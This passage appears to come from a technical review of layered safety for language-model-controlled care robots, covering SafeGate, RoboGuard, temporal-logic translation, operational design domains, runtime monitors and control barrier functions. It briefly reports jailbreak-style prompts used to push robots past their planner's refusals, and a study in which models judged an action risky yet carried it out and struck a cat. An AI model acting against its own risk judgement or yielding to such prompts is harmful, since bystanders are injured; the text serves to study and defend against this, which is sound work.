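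| The route crosses a bathroom with the cameras on | Ethics | Deny, or send it back for another route |

An ordinary program can do most of this work. It can look up the visitor's permissions, compare 13:30 with the rest hours, and find the bathroom on a floor plan. The missing water step is harder to catch because every step in the plan is fine. It takes a person or another language model to understand what "bring water if needed" requires and notice that the step is missing.

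### SafeGate's list of hazards

SafeGate, a gate by Obi and colleagues that checks commands for dangers before planning, covers only part of the user layer. It doesn't check who gave the command, and it can't compare a plan with the request because no plan exists yet.

The design takes its concepts from two international standards, ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes a person to a hazard. Obi and colleagues call a command safe if carrying it out never leads to a *foreseeable* hazardous situation, so whether a command counts as safe depends heavily on what the system can foresee.

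A language model does the foreseeing. It receives the command, the scene description, a profile of the person the robot will serve, and a statement of the robot's abilities. It then works through a matrix of three levels of information and four kinds of hazard. For the command "take a cup of tea to the resident in Room 12", the twelve cells might contain these (invented) entries:

| Information used | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
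|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task: the command alone | Hot tea can scald | A robot holding out a hot cup may startle someone | A full cup is hard to carry level | Someone may knock the cup over later |
| Deployment: adds the scene | People are walking in the corridor | Opening the closed door intrudes on the resident | The camera works badly in the dim corridor | The only free surface is a stool by the bed |
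| User: adds the person's profile | The resident's hands shake | The resident is afraid of the robot | The resident can't hear its spoken warning | Nobody knows if the resident can swallow safely |

For each hazard, the model records how the harm would occur, how severe it would be, whether anything can prevent it, and how certain the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones. It is instructed to flag an unknown fact about the person rather than assume the answer is safe.

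SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library. A template for hot liquids, for example, contains safety conditions with blanks for the object and the person. If no template fits, the system prompts the user to write one, which is a lot to expect of a caregiver making a simple request, such as serving someone a cup of tea.

### The rules of the gate

An ordinary program now applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits. "Severe" means high or critical, the top two of five grades.

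1. Reject if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
2. Defer if nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a critical fact is missing.
5. Defer if the model has listed a critical hazard but isn't certain about it.
6. Otherwise, authorise.

Deferring corresponds to the "clarify" verdict in the three-layer design. The system usually asks a question and reruns the analysis with the answer. If a template is missing, however, no answer helps until somebody extends the library.

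The same hazard list always produces the same verdict, and an auditor can see which rule produced it. But the first rule applies only to severe hazards. If the tea delivery is certain to startle the resident and the model grades this as moderate, the gate authorises it. This contradicts Obi and colleagues' statement that once a command reaches the last rule, all its identified hazards are preventable.

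### The task contract

For an authorised command, SafeGate fills in the blanks in the matching templates and combines their conditions into a Task Safety Contract. The contract for the tea might contain one condition of each type:

- An invariant must hold in every state. While the robot is holding a hot drink, the cup has a lid on.
- A guard must hold just before a certain action. Before the robot goes through a door, the door is open.
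- An abort condition must never become true. A hot drink without a lid is within 0.5 metres of a person.

The planner receives these conditions in plain language and writes a plan, such as "pick up the tea, go to Room 12, hand over the tea". A checker works out the state after each step, including where things are, what is hot or sealed, which doors are open and how close people are. It tests the conditions with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. After the first step of this plan, the robot would be holding a hot cup with no lid, so the invariant fails, and the checker reports the step and the condition. A corrected plan puts the lid on and opens the kitchen door before the robot picks up the cup. If the planner doesn't produce a valid plan within a fixed number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. During the run, a monitor tests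 the same conditions around every action. If one fails, the monitor halts the robot, and the planner can't override it.

A Task Safety Contract lists what must be true of the run, much like the guarantee G, but it states no assumption A, so despite its name it isn't an assume-guarantee contract. It implicitly assumes that the scene description is correct. If the lid is on in the description but is actually lying on the counter, the solver will approve a plan that spills the tea.

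### How well SafeGate works

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages, up to the verdict, on a benchmark of 230 synthetic tasks. They compared SafeGate with two plain language models that had only a prompt, and with two systems that turn safety rules into formal logic. One of these is SELP, a planner that takes its constraints from the command. The other is RoboGuard, by Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. The published percentages correspond to these counts, which add up to 229 tasks:

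| System | Harmless tasks authorised (of 83) | Unsafe tasks authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous tasks deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot defer |

SafeGate held up six harmless tasks. It asked a question about four of them and rejected two outright.

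SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so the first two rows show what its matrix, templates and rules add. Both systems stopped every unsafe task, but plain GPT-4o also stopped nearly half of the harmless ones. SafeGate's additions therefore let far more harmless tasks through without making the gate measurably safer. SELP authorised slightly fewer harmless tasks than SafeGate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

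The last column covers ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate did worse on these, asking only 13 times out of 46, while plain GPT-4o asked 42 times. Obi and colleagues argue that structured reasoning can resolve some of these tasks, but say the deferral mechanism needs more work. In a care home, a robot that doesn't ask which bottle someone means could deliver the wrong medicine.

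The zero failures in the middle column come from 100 tasks, so the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%, even if the tasks are a fair sample of real requests. They may not be, because the same team produced the benchmark and the first set of templates.

The other two tests add little evidence. SafeGate blocked every task in 30 simulated household scenes, while RoboGuard authorised 28. But all 30 tasks were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. For the test on a real robot, Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results: the templates caught unsafe commands, the system requested new templates when it needed them, and the invariants were useful during the run. They give no separate figures for the contracts or the solver, so most of the evidence for SafeGate concerns its gate.

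### RoboGuard: general rules on a particular map

RoboGuard starts from a few general rules in English. In their experiments, Ravichandran and colleagues used "respect privacy", "do not physically harm anyone" and "stay away from hazardous areas". The robot maintains a map of the regions it can reach and the objects and people it has found. A language model goes through the rules one at a time, works out what each means on the current map, and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If the map shows a person and a doorway, the formulas might be

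always (not goto(person_1))

always (if goto(doorway_1), then eventually not goto(doorway_1))

so the robot must never drive up to that person, and it must leave the doorway again if it goes there. This model is separate from the planner and never reads the user's request, so a hostile request can't talk it out of the rules.

A program then turns the combined formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them, and follows the arrows for each action in the plan. If the last state is an accepting state, the plan satisfies the formula and goes ahead.

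Ravichandran and colleagues say that a failed plan is repaired to keep as much of the user's request as safety allows, but their published algorithm discards the plan and returns only the safety formula. A robot can satisfy "never drive up to this person" by standing still, so if one of three requested visits is forbidden, the other two residents could miss their visits as well.

The main experiment tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour in three simulated environments, using prompts designed to get past the planner's own refusals. RoboGuard reduced the share of harmful requests the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share was 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and the map. RoboGuard still allowed all the harmless tasks. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, it stopped every harmful request. Each check took one call to a language model.

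The 2.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the SafeGate benchmark, where RoboGuard authorised 39 unsafe tasks out of 100. Differences between the tests probably explain the gap. RoboGuard does well when a plan breaks one of its rules at a place on its map. Many of SafeGate's tasks are dangerous because some fact is missing, and RoboGuard has no mechanism for requesting it. A success rate for a user layer therefore means little without a description of the requests used to test it.

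RoboGuard also depends on its map. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no formula protecting anyone and let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard wrote the formula and blocked the collision. If the robot had failed to recognise the person, RoboGuard would not have written the formula. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) addresses this problem in unknown surroundings with a system that performed about as well as one given the true context.

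RoboGuard isn't a user layer in the strict sense, because it uses the map and a strict user layer can't use any observation of the surroundings. Bensalem and colleagues add that RoboGuard uses the map only to write rules about particular actions, and never determines whether the robot should be operating in those surroundings.

### From a sentence to a formula

RoboGuard's plans are safe only by the standard of the formulas its language model writes. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they measured its effect by removing the model's step-by-step reasoning. The share of harmful requests carried out rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, because the model left out some rules and got others wrong. Even the doorway formula above, which they present as a good example, has a fault. The model's explanation requires the robot to leave "immediately", but the formula uses "eventually", which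 would let the robot block the exit for an hour.

Tests of an earlier system showed that translation is the weak point. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate safety rules into temporal logic, asked experts to check the formulas, and had a program remove any action that would break them. In two sets of simulated household tests, the robot followed the rules in 100% of runs with checked formulas, and in 84% and 94% with unchecked ones. When the rules were in the planner's prompt, with no outside check, the robot followed them in 56% of runs in both sets.

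Newer models translate better but still make dangerous mistakes. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from software projects, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2, a model from about a year ago, did best and was right on the first attempt 83% of the time. But one short requirement allowed an action except under two conditions, and the six models got it right only 17% of the time. Four of them failed on all five attempts.

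The home's rule about rest periods has the same form, since the robot may enter bedrooms except during rest hours. A correct formula is

always (if it is rest time, then the robot does not enter)

and the typical mistake is to write

always (if it is not rest time, then the robot may enter)

The second version forbids nothing, although it looks reasonable. If the robot enters Room 18 at 13:30, the "if" part is false, so the whole statement counts as true. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, this time within a single rule. The models also did badly (27%) on a requirement that let one user talk while the others could only listen. They often left out one of the two groups, which matters here because the user layer's rules depend on people's roles.

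Many sentences have no single correct formula, so better translation won't solve the whole problem. *LTLGuard* (2026) includes requirements with several plausible translations that aren't equivalent. "Do not disturb during rest periods" might forbid the robot to enter, or only to speak, and it might not apply to a resident who is awake and thirsty. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of aerospace requirements, the most common failure came from such ambiguity or missing context, often about timing. In those cases the models tended to default to "eventually", as RoboGuard's model did at the doorway.

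Someone has to decide what each policy and request means. For the home's standing policies, a manager and an expert can do this once and check the formulas, as Yang and colleagues' experts did. Requests are harder because caregivers make new ones all day, with no logic expert there to check the formulas. Bensalem and colleagues list formalising both as an open problem, but formalising the policies looks much closer to being solved.

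### When the list is incomplete

SafeGate avoids some of these difficulties because people write its templates in advance. However, its fixed rules can act only on the hazards that the language model lists. If the model overlooks the risk of scalding, no rule fires and the gate authorises the tea. The contract then contains no condition about a lid, so the solver and the monitor don't check for one either. Bensalem and colleagues note more generally that a deterministic check always gives the same answer, which may still be wrong.

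A longer list of templates helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls it infeasible to list every common-sense limit on a robot's behaviour. Models also miss some ordinary hazards. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), models had trouble recognising fall and trip hazards even with extra data about the scene, and falls are an obvious danger in a home for elderly people.

The model must also grade the hazards it finds, and the car industry offers good evidence on how well models do this. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on automotive hazard analyses. The models were good at naming who was at risk but often left out important context, such as a downhill road. The best score for grading severity was 0.514 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare grades as heavily as common ones. A simple program with a few rules about speed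 and pedestrians scored 0.444, higher than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, which had helped RoboGuard, made the grading worse. SafeGate's first two rules need the same kind of judgement, though for care robots rather than cars. If the model grades a severe hazard as moderate, neither rule applies.

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in control of a simulated robot arm. When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve recognised the danger in more than 87% of the hazardous cases. When they controlled the arm, only two refused more than 70% of the time. In one scene, GPT-6 Astra judged it risky to close a microwave with a cat in the way of the door, but when it controlled the arm, it closed the door and hit the cat. In about half of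 the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. These results are a good argument for a separate check that considers only the risk, even if the same model does the planning.

But the models were shown the cat before they answered. In 34 of the 91 hazardous scenes, the instruction is ordinary and only the picture shows the danger. A user layer that must decide before any observation would approve "close the microwave" every time, leaving the layers below to protect the cat.

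## The operational layer: checking that the robot is where it was certified to act

The operational layer takes an approved plan and uses the robot's sensors to decide whether its certificate covers the surroundings. Its contract, (A_O, G_O), assumes that the plan meets the user layer's guarantee. In return, Bensalem and colleagues have the layer guarantee four things:

- The robot stays within its operational design domain (ODD).
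- It keeps to the current limits on its autonomy.
- No part of the plan that would take it outside the ODD goes ahead.
- If it leaves the ODD, it enters a minimal risk condition.

The first of these guarantees, that the robot will always stay within its ODD, can't be met, because no check can stop a light bulb from failing. If it could be met, the last guarantee would be unnecessary. A more realistic guarantee is that the robot acts normally only inside the ODD and starts its fallback within a stated time of leaving. The assumption is also stronger than it needs to be. A light reading is just as accurate when the plan breaks a rule, but in that case the contract requires nothing of the layer.

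### Operational design domains

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from self-driving cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, divides driving automation into six levels. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an ODD, which is roughly the operating conditions for which the makers designed the system, including limits on place, weather and time of day. A car at level 3 or 4 drives itself only within its ODD, while a car at level 5 has no such limits.

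A second standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023), specifies how to write down an ODD. The 2022 draft sorts the conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). According to the draft, boundaries should be objective, such as less than 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour. One condition can also depend on another. In the draft's example, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

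A robot outside its ODD loses the evidence that it is safe, because its makers tested it under other conditions. It hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous, though. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that performance may drop outside the ODD without causing a safety problem.

No list of conditions is complete, so the designer must decide how to treat conditions that aren't on it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts ODDs to farm machines, describes two options from an industry format called OpenODD. A restrictive ODD excludes any condition it doesn't mention, and a permissive ODD allows it. If nobody had listed cats, a robot with a permissive ODD could close the microwave door on one. A restrictive ODD would stop the robot, but it would also stop it for harmless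 unlisted conditions, such as a Christmas tree in the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues give a robot's ODD five dimensions. They take the first three from existing ODD standards and add the last two for robots that work inside institutions. The examples and sources of information here are illustrative:

| Dimension | What it covers | Condition in the care home | How the robot finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
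| Physical | Geometry, obstacles, movement | The doorway is wide enough | Laser scan |
| Perceptual | Working sensors, visibility | The corridor is bright enough for the camera | Light reading |
| Contextual | Time of day, crowding, access | No procedure is under way in the room | Room schedule |
| Governance | Authorisation, policy zones | The medicine store is open to robots today | Permissions database |
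| Social | Restricted roles, privacy | The resident isn't getting dressed | Someone tells it |

The lower rows depend mostly on records and people. If a nurse forgets to enter the procedure in the schedule, better sensors are unlikely to help.

Bensalem and colleagues accept that the dimensions of an ODD may interact, but they treat each one as separately certifiable when checking whether the robot is inside the ODD. This can't work for every ODD. A robot might be safe in a dim, empty corridor and in a bright, crowded one, but not in a corridor that is both dim and crowded. Separate checks on light and crowding must either allow the dangerous combination or forbid one of the safe ones. The rain example in the ISO draft has the same form, and the draft requires developers to write such relationships down.

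### From sensor data to a verdict

The layer works in four steps:

1. It collects sensor data, ξ, and computes the world-state estimate, ŵ.
2. It works out a risk score, the probability that the surroundings are outside the ODD.
3. It compares the score with a threshold and gives a fixed yes-or-no verdict.
4. After a yes, it passes the plan on unchanged. After a no, it cuts the plan down to the parts that are still valid, or starts a fallback such as a stop or a human takeover.

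The published formula for the risk score is R_O(ŵ) = P(ŵ ∉ W_ODD), where ŵ is the estimated world state and W_ODD is the set of world states in the ODD. Taken literally, this is the probability that the *estimate* lies outside the ODD, which is always 0 or 1 because the layer already has the estimate. The useful quantity is P(w ∉ W_ODD | ξ), the probability that the true state w is outside the ODD given the sensor data ξ.

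In the care home, the layer finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. It removes the visit to that room from the plan, keeps the visits to Rooms 12 and 18, and notifies the caregiver.

The corridor to Room 12 is dim but still within the ODD, provided that the robot keeps below a speed v_max. Bensalem and colleagues give no value for v_max, but a designer could derive one from the robot's stopping distance. Suppose that in this light the camera recognises a person from 1 metre away and takes one second to do it, and that the robot must stop at least 0.5 metres short. Suppose also that its brake takes off 0.6 metres per second every second, which fits the earlier brake that stopped within 0.3 metres from a speed of 0.6. The robot travels v metres while it recognises the person and v²/1.2 metres while it brakes, so

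v + v²/1.2 ≤ 0.5

and v can be at most about 0.38 metres per second. The designer might round this down to 0.35. Even then, the limit is only right for someone standing still, and a resident walking towards the robot would call for a lower one.

### The autonomy envelope

A yes doesn't give the robot complete freedom. The layer also sets an autonomy envelope, E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H). L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools the robot may use, and H is the longest it may act before the next checkpoint. The layer then reports one of three states, which might look like this in the corridor (again with invented values):

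| State | Corridor | L | Π | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Bright | Acts alone | Drive, talk, carry and hand over drinks | 60 seconds |
| Degraded | Dim | Asks before entering a room | Drive slowly, talk, carry cold water only | 10 seconds |
| Minimal risk condition | Too dark | None | Stay stopped, call for help | Until a person clears it |

Without the middle state, the robot would have to stop every time a bulb failed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, also concludes from earlier research on faults that a division into working and not working isn't enough. Some faults still allow the car to drive with reduced capability, and others leave it able only to reach a safe stop.

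Bensalem and colleagues require changes to the envelope to be conservative, which means that worse conditions must lead to less autonomy. They don't say how the robot regains autonomy when conditions improve. If the light level hovers around the boundary, the robot could switch between states every few seconds. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a stricter condition for restoring autonomy than for reducing it.

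### When stopping isn't safe

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow corridor meets this definition, even if a resident with a walking frame can't get past. Brettin and colleagues warn that a minimal risk manoeuvre, the movement that leads to the stop, can itself be unsafe. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it. They judged this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

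In a post on the standard, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The attainable condition is the best the system can reach in its present state, and the expected condition is the best a fully working system could reach with the same vehicle in the same place. If the robot's laser scanner fails in the corridor, it may only be able to stop where it is, while a robot with a working scanner could pull into an alcove. Under the proposal, stopping in the corridor counts as a failure, though it may still be the right thing to do. Without this distinction, a designer could call any stop a minimal risk condition, and the fourth part of G_O would be very easy to satisfy.

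Handing over to a human has a similar problem. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't control the car and the automatic system isn't designed to drive there. They therefore propose that the vehicle, with or without an operator, should go only where it can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. The same rule would suit the care home, since human takeover is one of the operational layer's fallbacks.

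### Why a fixed verdict can be wrong

Bensalem and colleagues make this verdict deterministic, like those of the user layer. They call this an engineering choice, made mainly because random verdicts would be hard to audit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which works out a safety case for cars leaving their ODD, separates three claims that need support: the car classifies the conditions correctly, recognises that they amount to an exit, and then carries out the manoeuvre. Determinism doesn't establish any of these claims, and a deterministic verdict can still be wrong. If the light sensor reads 60 lux (a unit of brightness) in a corridor that is really at 40, the layer will give the wrong verdict every time it gets that reading.

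A numerical example shows how often this might happen. Suppose the ODD requires at least 50 lux. Out of 1,000 trips, the corridor is too dark (40 lux) on 50 and dim but acceptable (70 lux) on the other 950. The sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 lux. The layer permits the trip if the reading is at least 50 plus a margin:

| Margin (lux) | Dark trips permitted (of 50) | Acceptable trips stopped (of 950) |
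|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 22 |
| 5 | 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 1 | 151 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 475 |

With no margin, the layer permits 16% of the dark trips. A margin of 10 lux cuts this to about 2%, but the robot refuses about one acceptable trip in six. With a margin of 20 lux, it refuses half of the acceptable trips.

The best margin depends on how much worse a false permit is than a needless stop. At a reading of exactly 60 lux, the risk score is about 1.2%, so the corridor is 85 times as likely to be acceptable as too dark. A margin of 10 is right if a false permit is about 85 times as bad. If it is only 19 times as bad, the margin should be 5. These ratios depend on how often the corridor is dark, which may change over the years.

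Improving the estimate helps more than adjusting the margin. If the layer averages four readings with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 5 lux. With a margin of 5, the layer would then permit a dark trip about once in 15,000 trips and stop an acceptable one about once in 800. But averaging doesn't correct a sensor that always reads 20 lux too high.

### Monitors that others have built

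Many conditions in an ODD are not as easy to measure as light. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could recognise such conditions in road pictures without special training. The researchers collected 2,320 images of 232 conditions, from road markings to types of weather, and compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo, all old models by now. The best prompts defined each condition, asked for step-by-step reasoning and divided the work among several "experts", for example one for signs and one for weather. The test measured only recall, the share of conditions that a model found, so it covers missed conditions, one column of the lighting table, but not false alarms. Most of the images show daytime scenes, and the researchers left out moving things such as pedestrians.

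Recognising the listed conditions isn't enough if the robot's own perception fails under them. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor. An ODD monitor checks the stated operating conditions, an out-of-distribution monitor rejects inputs unlike the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor rejects inputs that the model is likely to get wrong. They tried this approach on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Any test of such a monitor has to count the correct detections it rejects as well as the errors it catches, because a monitor that rejected every image would let no errors through but would be useless.

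A monitor also has to warn early enough. The ISO draft calls for predicting an exit with enough time to respond, and *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) does something similar for a patrol robot whose uncertainty about each part of a maze grows while it is elsewhere. An ordinary monitor raises the alarm when the uncertainty crosses a critical value, but the new one does so earlier, when the robot leaves a precomputed set of safe states. In one run, the robot loitered in part of the maze, and the monitor warned well before two neglected areas became critical. It gave no false alerts and took 0.3 milliseconds per step. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran only three trials per setup, and the monitor checks patrol coverage rather than a full ODD.

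Most recent work on robots that run on vision-language-action models tries to detect failing tasks instead. *SAFE* (2025) gives each moment of a run a failure score. If the score passes a threshold, the robot aborts or a person takes over. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets limits using past runs. In the simplest version, a designer takes the scores of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 90th lowest. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of causing a false alarm, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. That requirement is a serious problem for an operational layer, whose job is to detect changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make such detectors more robust to these changes by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered examples. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) treats the threshold as a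 compromise between false alarms and early detection, much like the margin in the corridor.

None of these detectors can replace an ODD check. A robot could deliver water to Room 15 during the procedure with no sign that the task was failing. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) comes a little closer, because it looks for unusual behaviour in a mobile robot and a ship, including behaviour caused by wind, waves or faulty sensor data. But the robot data were too uniform for a robustness test, so the researchers ran it only on the ship.

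Whatever the monitor, someone has to specify what it is for. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what each monitored condition needs, and for the corridor the entries might be:

- Assumption: the light is at least 50 lux.
- Signal: the average of four readings, updated every second.
- Threshold: 55 lux.
- Response and deadline: stop in the nearest alcove within ten seconds.
- Authority: the nurse on duty decides when the robot may continue.

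The same paper notes that monitors can fail too, for example because their information is stale, their thresholds are wrong, or they send so many alerts that people stop responding. It therefore calls for essential protection on the robot itself that keeps working when a central monitor fails.

### The figure from OffTopicEval

Bensalem and colleagues set the operational layer's success rate at p_O = 0.90 in their worked example. They call their estimates illustrative but empirically grounded, and the evidence for this one is a test of chatbots. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments, and checked whether they refused questions outside those jobs. The off-topic questions were multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. In a harder version, another model rewrote each question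 to look relevant to the job.

According to Bensalem and colleagues, "frontier" models miss 12.24% of plain off-topic questions, and this rises to 70.72% when the questions are disguised. The results for individual models in English are quite different:

| Model | Plain questions missed | Disguised questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 30.3% | 95.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 0.7% | 71.3% |
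| Gemma-3 (27B) | 5.8% | 81.8% |
| Average of these three | 12.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% |

The 12.24% is the average of only three open-weight models, and Llama accounts for most of it. The leading closed models of the time did much better. The text of Lei and colleagues already contains the mistake of giving 70.72% as the new rate. The new rate is 82.96%, an increase of 70.72 percentage points from 12.24%.

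These numbers would be irrelevant even if they were corrected, because no question in the test concerns a robot's surroundings. A chatbot's refusal to solve an algebra problem doesn't show that it can tell whether a corridor is too dark. The test is closer to the user layer's job of deciding whether a request is appropriate. Bensalem and colleagues say they assume a purpose-built checker instead of a raw language model, but they give no results for such a checker.

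They also treat a miss rate as if it were the layer's failure rate. A checker can miss an exit from the ODD only on runs where the robot leaves it. If the robot is outside its ODD on 5% of runs and the checker misses 12.24% of those, it wrongly permits only about 0.6% of all runs. For missed exits alone to bring p_O down to 0.90, the robot would have to be outside its ODD on 82% of runs, and nobody would certify a robot for a building where that happened. The layer can also fail in other ways, for instance by stopping the robot in a bad place, so the true p_O could be higher or lower than 0.90, and the OffTopicEval results don't indicate which.

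## The functional layer: keeping motion and force within limits

While the robot is moving, the functional layer receives each command before it reaches the motors and can change it. The layer's contract, (A_F, G_F), assumes that the surroundings are within the ODD and that the robot's speed is at most v_max, the limit from the operational layer. Under these assumptions, the layer in Bensalem and colleagues' design guarantees no collisions, no contact force above a limit f_max, and a correction or safe stop after any violation.

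In the care home, the layer makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the arm's force while the robot hands over a glass in Room 12.

This contract treats staying within v_max as an assumption (A_F), but it should be a guarantee (G_F). The functional layer sets the robot's final speed, so if it lets the robot exceed v_max, it makes its own assumption false and satisfies the contract vacuously. A_F should include only the assumption that v_max is low enough for the corridor.

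### Three tools

The first tool is a monitor that checks the run against rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. One rule might be that the distance d to the nearest person is always at least 0.5 metres. The monitor gives the run a signed margin as well as a yes or no:

ρ = min over times t of (d(t) − 0.5)

If the robot must always keep a distance of at least 0.5 metres, the margin is +0.1 when its closest approach was 0.6 metres and −0.1 when it was 0.4 metres. A rule with "eventually" uses the largest margin over time instead of the smallest, and a rule with "and" uses the lower of its two margins. Joining a distance limit to a force limit with "and" compares metres with newtons, so the designer has to rescale them first.

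A shrinking margin gives a warning before the robot breaks the rule. Bensalem and colleagues want the monitor to step in when it detects or anticipates a violation, but in their appendix the fallback starts only once the margin is below zero. By then the robot is already too close, so a designer should pick a threshold above zero.

The second tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or more when the robot is safe. A filter corrects each command so that h never falls below zero.

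The third tool is a safe envelope, which the designer computes in advance by simulation. Much like the critic that Tayal and Nambi trained, the envelope shows from which states the robot can still avoid harm. It can account for dangers further ahead than a simple barrier can. For example, it might rule out a narrow alcove because the robot couldn't get out if somebody followed it in. A barrier on distance would allow every step into the alcove as long as the person was far enough away.

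When the barrier and the envelope conflict, the barrier takes precedence. Bensalem and colleagues justify this by calling the barrier's correction "independent of model accuracy". But a barrier needs a model of how commands change the robot's state, and they say in their appendix that this model must be sufficiently accurate. The barrier's advantage is instead that it uses the latest measurements, whereas the simulations may not match the building. It would be safer to apply both limits whenever some command satisfies both, and to drop the envelope only when none does.

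### A barrier in one dimension

In the corridor, d is the distance between the robot and a resident, and d_min is the smallest distance the designer allows. The obvious barrier is

h = d − d_min

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set if h is never falling at the edge, where h = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the modern condition, which applies everywhere in the set. In its simplest form it is

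rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where the gain α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the limit quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Let u be the robot's speed towards the resident, with a negative value if it backs away, and let v_h be the fastest that the resident might approach. In the worst case, the distance shrinks at u + v_h, so the condition becomes

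−(u + v_h) ≥ −α(d − d_min)

and therefore

u ≤ α(d − d_min) − v_h

With d = 1.5 metres, d_min = 0.5 metres, α = 1 per second and v_h = 0.5 metres per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the designer instead allows for a brisk walk, with v_h = 1.5 metres per second, the limit becomes −0.5 metres per second, so the robot must back away at 0.5 metres per second or more.

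The guarantee therefore depends on the designer's guess about how fast people walk. Suppose the designer assumes a speed of 0.5 and the resident walks at 1.5. A robot that always moves at the highest speed the filter permits comes closer than d_min after 0.7 seconds. It touches the resident after 1.4 seconds, even though it is backing away by then and the filter has applied its formula correctly throughout.

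A cautious guess also causes a problem, because even with v_h = 0.5, the limit falls to zero at a distance of 1 metre, which is too far away to hand anyone a glass. For the handover, the designer has to relax the distance limit and rely on the force limit.

The formula also assumes the robot can change speed instantly. In the first example, it may require the robot to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared, but the brake in the lighting example can deliver only 0.6. Reducing α to 0.77 keeps the required deceleration within the brake's limit and lowers the permitted speed to 0.27 metres per second. Another solution is a higher-order barrier, which limits acceleration instead of speed.

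### Changing a command as little as possible

A real robot has several limits at once and can move in more than one direction. At each step, the filter takes the desired command u_des and finds the command u that minimises

½‖u − u_des‖²

while meeting every barrier condition. This is a quadratic program, which means that the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the conditions are linear in u.

In the first corridor example, the filter leaves a command of 0.3 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 0.8 to 0.5. If the command also includes a sideways speed of 0.2, the filter doesn't change it, so the robot can still steer around the resident. Ames and colleagues add that the same condition drives the robot back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out.

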